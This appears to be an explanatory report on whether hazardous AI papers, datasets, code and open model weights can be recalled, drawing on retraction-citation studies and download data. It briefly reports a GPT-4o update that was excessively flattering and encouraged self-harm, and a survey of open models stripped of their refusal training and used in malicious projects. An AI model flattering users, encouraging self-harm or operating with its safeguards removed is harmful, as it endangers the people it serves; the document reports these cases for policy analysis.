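# Can dangerous AI papers, code or model weights be recalled after release?

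## What a recall is and how to tell whether it worked

People who build AI publish much of their work, including research papers, datasets, code and sometimes model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Weights and the code to run them together make a working model. Occasionally one of these artifacts turns out to be dangerous after release, and somebody tries to take it back. A developer deletes the files, a journal retracts the paper, a hosting platform removes copies that other people uploaded, or a regulator orders one of them to act. Broadly, a recall is any attempt after release to stop people obtaining or using such an artifact (EU law defines the word more narrowly). An artifact is hazardous if its use could cause serious harm.

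Removing one copy of a file is easy, but ending its use is hard, and may be impossible for model weights that anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. A recall can still do some good, because many people who want a file will not search very hard for a second source. To tell whether a recall worked, we need to find out how much it reduced use, and among whom.

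### Who holds the copies

A journal controls the official copy of a paper on its website, but not the PDFs on readers' laptops or any version the authors posted on a preprint server. A reader who has understood a method no longer needs the paper.

Curators usually release a dataset on a download page they run, and copies then spread elsewhere. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that people kept downloading MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, from the file-sharing site Academic Torrents after its creators took it down, and that datasets other researchers had built from it also stayed online. The copy on Academic Torrents is a mirror, which is a copy that someone other than the original publisher keeps at another address or account. The reworked datasets are derivatives, a term that also covers models made by changing, compressing or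 merging earlier ones.

Much AI code sits on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work and anyone can copy a whole public project with a single command. Code also matters to the recall of other artifacts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that malicious actors can use code to reproduce the components that a developer has held back.

Whether a developer can recall model weights depends almost entirely on whether they ever left its servers. Users of a hosted model reach it only through the developer's or a provider's machines, and the provider can block any of them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI has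 released one of these too, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI deleted its page there, the downloaded copies would still run. The same weights can also be available from several places. Solaiman and colleagues list Meta's own websites, Hugging Face, the data-science site Kaggle and various partner companies as sources of Meta's Llama models, and they note that people can also share weights on USB sticks.

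In a withdrawal, the author or developer takes down the copy they control. In a takedown, a hosting platform removes a copy that someone else uploaded. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper, and it doesn't have to involve removing anything. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, gives four grounds for retraction, and danger is not one of them. *Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) summarizes the four as misconduct or honest error, duplicate publication, plagiarism, and unethical research.

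### Three goals

Somebody who recalls an artifact may want to stop new people from getting it, stop the people who have it from using it, or make everyone understand that they should not use it. A measure can serve one of these goals without serving the others. Deleting a download page can limit new downloads, but it doesn't affect people who already have a copy. A retraction mostly signals that people should not use the artifact. Only the provider of a hosted model can force existing users to stop, and even then they may move to another model.

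A recall can keep out some new users without keeping out all of them. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability (whether anyone has released a component) from accessibility (whether a given person has the hardware, skill and tools to use it). In early 2025, running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines required at least eight specialized processors costing about $200,000 in total, while some small compressed models ran on a personal computer. A recall that leaves only hard-to-use copies in circulation may therefore reduce use considerably, even though the artifact is still available.

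Whether a retraction's warning reached readers has to be measured separately from its effect on the number of citations. Zhu, Jia and Leung (2024), in *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, followed a random sample of 87 retracted biomedical papers and found 478 citations to them after retraction. Only 19 of the citing articles, or 4%, noted the retraction, so the warning reached almost none of the people who kept citing the papers.

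### Less use than there would have been

A recall has worked, to some degree, if people use the artifact less than they would have without the recall. Comparing use with the month before the recall is not enough, because interest in papers and models also rises and falls for other reasons.

Citations to a paper typically climb for a few years, peak and then drop quickly. *Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) found this pattern across several disciplines, and found that the drop has become faster over the years. Scientists' use of language models follows the same pattern over a shorter period. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through the scientific literature. Models from 2019 reached their peak use about four years after release, and models from 2023 after about a year and a half. With each later release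 year, the time to peak shrank by 27%, and the time a model spent above half its peak shrank by 23%. A developer who now withdraws a model a year or two after release is quite likely withdrawing one that scientists were about to abandon anyway.

Derivatives fade too. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, took an equation that describes how papers gather citations and fitted it to the number of models that people had fine-tuned (trained further for a purpose of their own) from each open model. The total after t months is

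c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ governs how soon interest peaks, σ how slowly it decays, and λ how attractive the model is next to its rivals. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and the total levels off at e^λ − 1. New derivatives dry up with nobody having recalled anything. The curve suited most of the models, though a minority had sudden jumps in popularity that it could not follow.

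Use of a model can fade on its own, which can make a recall look more effective than it was. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Meta's share of the traffic to open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). (The figures cover only each month's ten most-used open models, so "zero" means that Meta had dropped out of the top ten.) Meta had not recalled Llama; people had moved on to newer models, most of them Chinese. If Meta had withdrawn Llama in January 2025, a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the withdrawal look like a complete success.

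A recall that worked can also look as if it failed. Kühberger and colleagues compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of unretracted ones from the same journals and years. Among papers retracted within two years of publication, citations rose after the retraction, from 0.62 a year to 1.53. But citations of new papers normally climb, and those of the matching unretracted papers rose from 0.57 a year to 5.09. The retracted papers ended up with about 70% fewer citations a year than they would probably have had without the retraction.

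The same problem arises with Zhu and colleagues' larger set of 792 retracted papers with citations. About 30% of them had more citations after retraction than before, but this doesn't show that retraction had little effect, because ordinary papers can follow the same pattern. In the sample with controls, the odds of such an increase were about 38% lower for retracted papers than for ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues also treat the steady accumulation of later citations as a sign that retraction does little, but a running total can only go up. Their better evidence for a weak effect is that the number of citations after retraction did not differ significantly between the 87 sampled papers and their controls.

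The result then depends heavily on the choice of comparison papers. Kühberger and colleagues used a random paper from the same journal and year, but such a paper may have been less popular than the retracted one from the start, and on average theirs were. *The Retraction Penalty* describes a stricter method, which matches each treated paper with the ten papers from the same field and year whose yearly citations before the retraction were closest to its own, and uses those ten to estimate what would have happened without the retraction.

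Somebody judging a model's withdrawal could do the same with models of similar size, age and download history. But people who cannot get the withdrawn model may download one of the comparison models instead, which raises the comparison figure and makes the recall look more effective than it was. This problem matters more for models than for papers. Extrapolating the recalled model's own download curve avoids it, but early downloads are a poor guide to later ones. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues forecast 1.3 billion downloads of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within 75 days. More than a year later, Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads for all the Chinese models they tracked combined.

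### What there is to count

Nobody can directly observe the use of a downloaded artifact, so investigators rely on five proxies: citations, downloads, derivatives, applications and incidents. Each mismeasures use in a different way.

Citations are the easiest to collect, but they show that an author mentioned something, not that the author used it. Trišović had a language model read the citing sentences and classed only 22,504 of 108,514 citing papers, about a fifth, as having used the model they cited. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier caught only 58% of the genuine cases in a hand-labelled sample. The share was also higher for software-engineering datasets. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) found that 440 of 1,169 citations to 81 papers describing such datasets came with actual use of the data. Citations also arrive late. Anthropic retired its hosted model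 Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) reports that a third of the 172 biomedical papers citing it came out after that date. Those papers presumably describe work done while the model was still running. Finally, people who misuse an artifact don't usually publish a paper citing it.

Downloads are closer to the first goal, keeping new people from getting a copy, but the published counts are easy to misread. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files in a model's folder. By default these are small configuration files, so a "download" need not involve the weights. The counts also don't show how many different people downloaded a model, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers those figures only as a paid extra for large organizations. For datasets,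 everything one internet address fetches within five minutes counts as one download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. Automated test systems and bots that repeatedly fetch the same model inflate the totals. The counts also miss some use. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers, and that traffic through other sites, such as China's ModelScope, is not counted at all. They find that the other usage data available to them follow the same trends as downloads, so the figures are decent for comparing popular models over time.

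Download counts have two further defects as a measure of whether a recall worked. Bhandari and colleagues found that Hugging Face showed the public a running total with no history, so they had to start recording it daily themselves. An investigator who starts after the recall may have no earlier figures to compare against. Worse, the counter stops when the page is taken down, so downloads from that address fall to zero even if everyone switches to a mirror.

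Counting derivatives gives some idea of how far an artifact has spread beyond its publisher, but the records needed for a full count are incomplete. Fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name the model they came from (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*), and companies and laboratories hold many more models in private. Developers can try to build an identifying mark into the weights to recognize descendants later, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that such marks are harder to sustain once people can alter the model.

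A count also depends on which copies the analyst includes. Lambert and Brand leave out versions that people have only compressed to run on ordinary computers. That makes sense for studying who is building new models, but those are the copies to worry about in a recall. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed open models from which someone had stripped the training to refuse harmful requests. It counted 3,471 originals on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed repackagings, 52% of which came from three accounts that repackage other people's models. A count that followed Lambert and Brand's rule would leave out most of that supply.

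The same survey also counted applications, the programs that people build on top of a model. 10a Labs found 1,643 public projects on GitHub that integrated, recommended or defaulted to one of these stripped models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. This count is the closest public measure of how much the models are used. The projects are also evidence of where users get their models. Of the projects, 43% mentioned Ollama, a tool with its own model library that fetches and runs a model with one command, and only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications became more frequent as Ollama matured, before the number of stripped models surged. Monitoring only Hugging Face after recalling a model from it would therefore miss many users. The GitHub count also misses private code, such as a script that a criminal uses to run a model at home.

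Finally, a recall is meant to prevent incidents, but they are the hardest of the five measures to use. Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. They miss unreported harm and lean toward large companies in English-speaking countries, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats their counts as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that the entries are also mostly high-level. That makes it difficult to tie a given harm to a particular set of weights, let alone to a copy obtained after the recall. For rare and catastrophic harms, the count may be zero both before and after the recall, which would not show whether the recall worked.

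### Putting a number on it

Suppose that a recall stops some newcomers and leaves everyone who already has the artifact alone. Let H be the number of current holders who keep using it. Let F be the number of people who would have obtained it later, had there been no recall, and let q be the share of those people who find another copy anyway. Without the recall there would be H + F users. With it there are H + qF, and what these people go on doing is the residual use. The proportional reduction is therefore

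R = F(1 − q) / (H + F)

The formula assumes that everyone uses the artifact equally, that no holder stops because of the recall, and that F is fixed, although publicity about a recall can bring in new people. If nobody finds another copy (q = 0), the reduction is F / (H + F), which is the most a recall of this kind can achieve. This maximum shrinks as more of the eventual users get their copies before the recall.

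The numbers below are invented. They describe two groups who want the same model: ordinary users and people determined to misuse it.

| | Ordinary users | Determined misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Current holders who keep using it (H) | 1,000 | 10 |
| People who would have obtained it later (F) | 9,000 | 90 |
| Share of those who find another copy (q) | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Users without the recall (H + F) | 10,000 | 100 |
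| Users after the recall (H + qF) | 6,400 | 95.5 |
| Reduction (R) | 36% | 4.5% |

In both groups, 90% of the eventual users did not yet have the model, so the recall could have cut use by at most 90%. The difference between the groups comes entirely from q.

It is reasonable to expect q to differ in this direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) holds that removing a model from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. The word "casual" matters, because someone with a definite plan and a few free evenings can search mirrors, file-sharing sites and repackaged versions until they find a copy. Nobody can measure the gap in q between these groups from public data, because the people with the highest q also leave the fewest traces.

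The weakest assumption is that everyone uses the model equally. If each early holder in the ordinary group used the model ten times as much as each latecomer, the same recall would remove about 19% of use instead of 36%. The error could be far larger among misusers, because one person may account for most of the harm. The recall's effect would then depend mostly on whether that person already has a copy.

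So a recall can work on most users and fail on the few who matter most, and the usual statistics will not show it. Download counters combine ordinary users and misusers, so the total falls 36%, from 10,100 to about 6,500. That is the same percentage drop as for ordinary users alone, yet misusers' share of the model's users has risen from 1% to 1.5%.

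## How much retraction reduces the citation of papers

Retraction usually reduces citations. In the larger controlled studies, retracted papers received roughly half to two thirds fewer citations after retraction than they otherwise would have. A few studies found almost no effect, partly because their comparisons were weak and partly because the retractions came late or got little publicity. Nearly all of this evidence concerns biomedical papers, and it measures citation rather than misuse.

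### How journals retract papers and authors withdraw preprints

A retraction usually starts when somebody reports a problem, such as the authors or other scientists who have criticized the paper on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. The journal investigates and, if the problem is serious enough, publishes a retraction notice. Kühberger and colleagues cite an estimate that authors initiate about 60% of retractions, editors 20% and publishers 15%. Editors who suspect a serious problem but cannot prove it can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers without retracting the paper. A retracted paper normally stays on the journal's website, with the notice above it or a watermark on its pages.

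Retraction is often slow. For the papers that Kühberger and colleagues studied, the median delay between publication and retraction was about two years, and the mean was almost four. Mott, Fairhurst and Torgerson (2019), in *Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports*, found a longer median delay of five and a half years for clinical trial reports. They mention several causes from earlier research: journals often can't verify an accusation, the parties communicate badly, and some journals are unwilling even to consider accusations of misconduct.

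AI researchers often publish on arXiv, a preprint server that held about 2.6 million papers by November 2024. Authors can delete a submission only until arXiv announces it. After that, according to the arXiv help page *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal only adds a new version, which shows the reason for the withdrawal and has no download link. This version becomes the default page, but the submission history still links to the earlier versions, and anyone can read their full text. arXiv keeps them available deliberately, and another of its help pages, *Submission Version Availability*, calls each public version a permanent part of the scientific record. Neither page mentions an exception for dangerous material.

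Researchers can get withdrawn arXiv papers easily enough that they use them in bulk. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with arXiv to compile WithdrarXiv, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024, and released scripts for extracting the full text of some of them. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) gave language models the PDFs of 245 of these papers to test whether the models could find the errors that had led to the withdrawals. They also had the LaTeX source, the file used to typeset a paper, for 216 of them. For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of mathematics papers withdrawn as unoriginal, the researchers obtained LaTeX source that their software could read for 26 of 33 candidates.

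Rao and colleagues sorted the withdrawals by reason into ten categories, and danger is not one of them. The largest category, at about 40%, is serious error, followed by unfinished work and papers superseded by another publication. arXiv also requires a specific reason for each withdrawal and displays it publicly. An author who frankly explained why a paper was dangerous would therefore show readers what to look for in the earlier version, which is one click away.

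Other preprint servers have different rules. The biology server bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv remove posted papers only in extraordinary circumstances, according to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). Under the *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*, SSRN, owned by the publisher Elsevier, can withdraw a preprint whose journal version has been retracted, and it then takes down both the PDF and the abstract. A developer who may later want a paper removed should therefore check the server's policy before posting it.

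Rao and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of arXiv withdrawals and did not measure citations. The estimates below all come from journal retractions.

### What the comparison papers show

*Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) was one of the first studies of retraction with a control group. It compared biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with the papers printed immediately before and after each one in the same journal. There were 677 retracted papers, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing. Their citations fell by over 60% relative to the controls. Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, reports from the study's results that within a year the retracted papers were receiving 45% as many citations as the controls, and later 20%.

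Neighboring papers, like randomly chosen ones, are usually less popular than the retracted paper was. People check the papers they read and use, so problems in well-cited papers are more likely to be found. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with controls from the same journals and years. The retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the second year. If they would otherwise have kept their lead, retraction reduced their citations by 64% (1 − 0.47/1.3) by the second year. Comparing the two groups only after retraction suggests a smaller fall, 53%, because it leaves out that lead.

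The table gives the results of Kühberger and colleagues with the same correction applied. They followed papers for up to five years before and after retraction.

| Papers | Citations relative to controls, before retraction | Citations relative to controls, after retraction | Fall, if the lead would have lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühberger and colleagues, all papers | 1.25 | 0.41 | 67% |
| Same study, retracted within two years of publication | 1.09 | 0.30 | 72% |
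| Same study, retracted later | 1.24 | 0.48 | 61% |
| Mohasel Arjomandi, first year after retraction | 1.3 | 0.66 | 49% |
| Same study, second year after retraction | 1.3 | 0.47 | 64% |

The lead might have shrunk even without retraction, because papers that are unusually heavily cited for a few years often drop back toward the average. If it would have vanished completely, retraction reduced citations of the full set of papers Kühberger and colleagues studied by 59% rather than 67%. The true figure is probably between the two, close to what Furman and colleagues found for older papers.

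*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) uses a stricter comparison. It matched 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly as many citations up to the year of retraction. Retracted papers that already had some citations received fewer than their matches over the next five years. *The Retraction Penalty*, which similarly matches papers on yearly citations, also reports a sharp drop, according to Clancy. Differences in citations before retraction therefore do not account for the whole drop.

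Memon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in even this kind of matching. Scientists are fairly good at guessing which findings will hold up. Some may have been avoiding a bad paper before the journal retracted it, and its citations might have declined faster than those of an equally cited sound paper even without a retraction. In that case, the studies attribute to the retraction a decline that the paper's poor quality caused.

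A study without controls can be wrong by much more. In *Does retraction after misconduct have an impact on citations?*, Candal-Pedreira, Ruano-Ravina and colleagues (2020) studied 304 papers that journals had retracted for misconduct, all indexed in Medline, a database of biomedical research. They counted each paper's citations over equal periods before and after its retraction, typically 18 months each. The median was two citations in both periods, and they concluded that retraction made no difference to citations in the long term.

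But these were young papers, whose citations would normally have risen. Those whose citations stayed level were quite likely cited less than they would have been without the retraction.

Candal-Pedreira and colleagues also report that by the end of 2019 the median number of citations after retraction had risen to four, twice the number before. That count covers about 50 months, compared with 18 months before retraction. Dividing median citations by median months gives a rough rate of 0.08 citations a month after retraction and 0.11 before, so the doubling comes from the longer period.

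Candal-Pedreira and colleagues did find that median citations fell from 24 to 13, over equal periods before and after retraction, among the 21 papers with the most citations before retraction. Some of that may be chance, because a list of the most-cited papers in any period will include some that happened to be cited unusually often then. Memon and colleagues' matching deals with this problem, and they too found larger falls among well-cited papers, so the fall is probably not all chance.

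### Early and late retractions

The later a journal retracts a paper, the fewer citations it can prevent. The table shows this to some extent. Citations fell by 72% for papers retracted within two years and by 61% for those retracted later. The early group was also retracted before the years in which those papers would have been cited most, so the difference in citations prevented over a paper's lifetime is probably larger than these percentages suggest.

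Citations can fall substantially even after a late retraction, though this takes time. Mott and colleagues tracked monthly citations of 218 retracted reports of randomized trials for two years before and after retraction. They used an interrupted time series, which meant extending the trend from before retraction and comparing later citations with it. In the month after retraction, citations were 22.9% below the expected level. They then fell by a further 1.9% a month, relative to the trend, for 24 months. Citations of a matched set of unretracted trials showed no significant change.

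The monthly falls compound, so the share of expected citations that remains after m further months is

0.771 × 0.981^m

Twelve months after retraction, the trials were getting 61% of the citations they would otherwise have had, and after 24 months they were getting 49%. The loss over the whole two years was smaller, about 39%, because retraction had less effect in the early months. Mott and colleagues give the reduction after one year as 45.7%, but they add up the monthly percentages, and compounding them gives a one-year reduction of 39%. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 38% for the initial drop and from 0.4% to 3.5% for the monthly decline.

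Citations fall slowly after a retraction partly because of the usual publication delay. Papers that were in press when the journal retracted a trial still cite it when they appear, so a citation count taken six months after the retraction mostly reflects decisions people made before it.

The most discouraging result comes from a preprint by Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland (2026), described in Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. The researchers followed 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi, which they had reported to journals in 2019 over suspected integrity problems. Journals had retracted 23, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached some other notice to 41. The remaining 70 had no notice. Citations of the flagged and unflagged papers rose, peaked and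 declined in much the same way, and the researchers found little evidence that any kind of notice had made a meaningful difference.

Timing is their main explanation. The notices appeared on average five years after publication, and citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication. They suggest that the trials were already embedded in the literature and in databases by then. This is plausible, but delay cannot be the only explanation, because the trials in Mott and colleagues' collection were retracted after about as long and still lost citations.

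The study's small sample and choice of controls probably matter as well. With only 23 retracted papers, a moderate effect would be hard to detect. The unflagged papers are imperfect controls because Asemi wrote them too and the same critics had challenged them. If readers had become wary of all of Asemi's work, citations of the flagged and unflagged papers would have fallen together, and the comparison would show no difference.

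Jodi Schneider, who directs the Information Quality Lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Retraction Watch that the case study was valuable but that she was not convinced the result would generalize. Studd and colleagues replied that it should, because the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. In the comments under the article, they added that people should treat the finding as general until there is evidence against it, and they encouraged others to test it on different data.

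The variety of journals answers the worry that a single publisher had handled its notices badly. The other worries remain because all the papers share an author, a subject and a long delay before retraction. The larger studies, which cover many authors, are evidence against the general claim that retraction does nothing. The Asemi case better supports the narrower claim that citations may carry on almost as before if a journal takes five years to act and few people hear about the retraction.

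### Publicity, prominence and field

Of the 218 trials that Mott and colleagues followed, 154 were by two anesthesiologists, Yoshitaka Fujii and Joachim Boldt. Each had fabricated research on a huge scale, and the news media covered both cases widely. Mott and colleagues analyzed their papers separately from the other 64. Citations of the Fujii and Boldt papers dropped by 48% at once and stayed down. Citations of the other papers showed no significant immediate drop but declined by 1.8% a month relative to the trend. Compounded over 24 months, that decline leaves citations 35% below the expected level at the end, and about 20% below it over the two years as a whole.

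For an ordinary clinical trial retraction, 20% is probably a better guide than the 39% for the full sample. Publicity may not fully explain the difference, because Fujii and Boldt each had dozens of papers retracted, and a colleague could avoid all of either man's retracted papers by remembering his name.

LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2021) also predicted, using a computer model, that well-known false findings are easier to correct than obscure ones. Memon and colleagues were testing this prediction. In the model, a false finding spreads through a network of people, each of whom has not heard of it, believes it, or knows about the retraction. People pass on news of the retraction only to those who believe the finding, since nobody else has a reason to care. The news therefore travels further when more people believe the finding.

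The citation data mostly agree. Memon and colleagues grouped papers by how many citations they had before retraction. Papers with more citations lost more, both in number and as a percentage. The difference in percentage was significant between papers with one to eight citations and papers with more than 30, but not between either group and the middle one.

In the model, a late retraction works better than an early one, because by then more people are interested in hearing about it. It would still be a mistake to delay a recall on this basis, because the model covers only what people believe in the end, not what they did with the false finding while they believed it. Kühberger and colleagues' figures also point the other way, with larger falls in citations after early retractions.

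News coverage after a retraction doesn't always reduce citations, however. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, matched each of 144 papers that had at least four mentions in the news after retraction with three retracted papers that had none. Citations of the papers in the news rose after retraction, while those of the others did not change significantly. The ratio of citations after retraction to citations before it was about 1.9 times as high for the papers in the news. Blog posts and posts on X made no significant difference.

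The two studies cover different kinds of cases, which may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Mott and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues left out bulk retractions, where one notice covers several papers, so they may have missed many retractions from the largest fraud scandals. News coverage of Fujii and Boldt warned readers off everything the two had written, whereas coverage of a single paper warns some readers but introduces the paper to others. Some of the new citations may also come from editorials and articles about the retraction, which Zheng and colleagues did not count separately. Because they compared retracted papers only with each other, their study cannot show how many citations the papers in the news would have had without the retractions.

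The field of research may matter too, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, the median number of citations fell from four before retraction to one afterwards. But about 30% of the retracted papers that Zhu and colleagues studied, which were on a type of genetic molecule called microRNA, were cited more after retraction than before. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, describe an earlier study that compared citations over equal periods before and after retraction. Citations fell for 240 of the 250 biomedical papers in that study.

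None of these figures is adjusted for the age of the papers, and the methods differ, so the large apparent differences between fields may not be reliable. The ophthalmology researchers, for example, started counting a year after the retraction to leave out citations by authors who might not have heard about it. That also leaves out the year in which citations are still relatively high, which makes the retractions look more effective.

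Rao and colleagues describe systematic studies of retraction as rare or absent in computer science, so anyone predicting how retraction would affect citations of an AI paper has to use an estimate from medicine. Medical databases flag retracted papers more consistently than preprint servers do.

Of the retracted trials that Mott and colleagues found in PubMed, the main index of medical research, about 95% were marked as retracted. When a journal retracts a paper, its arXiv entry stays the same unless the author or an administrator acts on the retraction.

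### Effects on other papers

A retraction can also reduce citations of the authors' earlier papers. According to Clancy's summary of *The Retraction Penalty*, these citations were about 10% lower after a few years if somebody else had exposed the problem in the retracted paper. There was no detectable loss if the authors had reported it themselves, as they did in roughly 22% of retractions. A later study by the same team found that the penalty fell on the less eminent co-authors, while those in the top 10% by reputation lost almost nothing.

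A retraction can also reduce citations of related papers by unconnected authors. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) examined how more than 1,100 retractions affected citations of earlier papers on the same subjects. They identified these papers by overlapping subject keywords, excluded any that shared an author with the retracted paper, and used neighboring papers in the same journals as controls. Citations of the related papers fell by 5% to 10%, and the decline lasted. It was larger after retractions for fraud or misconduct than after those for honest mistakes.

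A fall of 5% to 10% is small for any one paper, but a retracted paper can have many related papers. If there were 50, each with four citations a year, together they would lose 10 to 20 citations a year, several times the three or so that Kühberger and colleagues estimate a retracted paper itself loses. Studies that use papers on the same subject as controls will understate the effect of a retraction if it has reduced the citations of those papers too.

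Azoulay and colleagues also found that fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields and less funding went into them. They think scientists avoided the tainted fields mostly to protect their reputations, though they could not rule out that scientists had simply learned that the fields' foundations were weak.

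## Why retraction notices do not reach readers or language models

Most authors who cite a retracted paper show no sign of knowing it was retracted. The journal posts its notice on one web page, but readers work from saved PDFs, old reference lists, reviews and, increasingly, answers from language models. In a large randomized trial, emailing people who had cited a retracted paper did not reduce later citations. Machine-readable labels look more promising, although the evidence for them is indirect.

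### From the journal's page to a saved PDF

Publishers and databases do not always label retracted papers. *Continued use of retracted papers*, by Hsiao and Schneider, describes a check of about 150 retracted papers on publishers' sites and in six databases. Publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs, and 74% of the papers had a link to the retraction notice. PubMed and Ovid MEDLINE labelled every paper, but CINAHL, a nursing database, labelled none.

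Publishers also use different labels for problem papers. In an MIT Technology Review article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Caitlin Bakker of the University of Regina lists "correction", "expression of concern", "erratum" and "retracted" among the labels. Software that searches for only one of these will miss some of the papers marked with the others.

A retraction notice doesn't change copies on preprint servers or PDFs that readers have already saved. Many PDFs carry a "Check for updates" button called Crossmark, which links to the paper's current status, but Tay writes in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that most readers never click it. Some reference managers, the programs that store a researcher's sources and format citations, now warn users about retracted papers. These warnings help people who are still writing,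 but someone whose article is already in print has little reason to look up its sources again.

Information from a retracted paper can also reach people who have never seen it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper and 35 later articles that repeated its methods or results. Another 161 articles cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Software that checks reference lists for retracted papers would not flag those 23.

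### What citing authors know

Hsiao and Schneider's study is the largest on whether citing authors mention a retraction. It covers 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed and 169,434 citations to them. From the citing articles that were open access, they extracted 48,134 citation contexts, each being the sentence or table cell that contains the citation. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, so most of the citing authors could have seen the notice before submitting. Only 722 of the 13,252 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

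The count of acknowledgments includes only citations with a word such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in or near the citing sentence, and citations of the retraction notice itself. It would miss an author who called a paper fraudulent without using one of those words, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. It is unlikely to be much higher, because several smaller studies in which researchers read each citation also found between 3% and 7%.

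Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before retraction. The share of citations in methods sections, where authors usually describe techniques they have used, fell only from 7.3% to 5.1%. Even an author who knows about a retraction may still use the paper. Of the 722 citations that acknowledged a retraction, 20 were for something the citing article used from the retracted paper. Most of the others (63%) mentioned the paper as related work, and 9% gave it as an example of bad science.

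Famous retractions are more likely to be noticed. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism was cited 502 times between 2011 and 2018, after its full retraction, and 72% of those citations mentioned the retraction. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, the figure was 47.5%. The warning can therefore reach most citing authors, but in Wakefield's case that took years of news coverage.

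### Emailing people who cited the paper

When a journal retracts a paper, people who have cited it find out only if they happen to see the notice, according to the Bennett Institute's *RetractoBot* page. The institute, at the University of Oxford, built RetractoBot to email them automatically.

DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, ran a randomized trial of emailing authors who had cited retracted papers. They assigned 7,958 retracted papers in PubMed published since 2000 to the email group and 7,963 to a control group. In January and early February 2024, they delivered 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in the email group. They waited three months so that articles already in press could come out, then counted new citations from May 2024 to May 2025.

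The emails had no detectable effect on citations. The estimated effect on the mean citation rate was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041), so a large reduction is very unlikely.

Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question in the emails, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions listed in theirs. Only about one in 16 emails got an answer, and people who were surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the figure for all citing authors could be lower.

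Most recipients learned something from the emails, yet citations didn't fall. The most likely reason is that the emails went only to people who had already cited the retracted paper, while the trial counted citations by anyone. Many of the new citations probably came from authors who had never cited it before. The trial is therefore good evidence that alerting past citers doesn't reduce total citations, but little evidence about whether the recipients themselves stopped citing the paper. Another possibility, suggested by DeVito and colleagues, is that reference managers were already warning authors in both groups. They plan to check whether an effect appears with longer follow-up.

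*Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, a smaller trial by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, started with 27 retracted clinical trials in osteoporosis and neurology, all by one research group. They found 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines that had used these trials as evidence. Removing the retracted trials would probably have changed the findings of 45 reviews and guidelines, 39 of them substantially.

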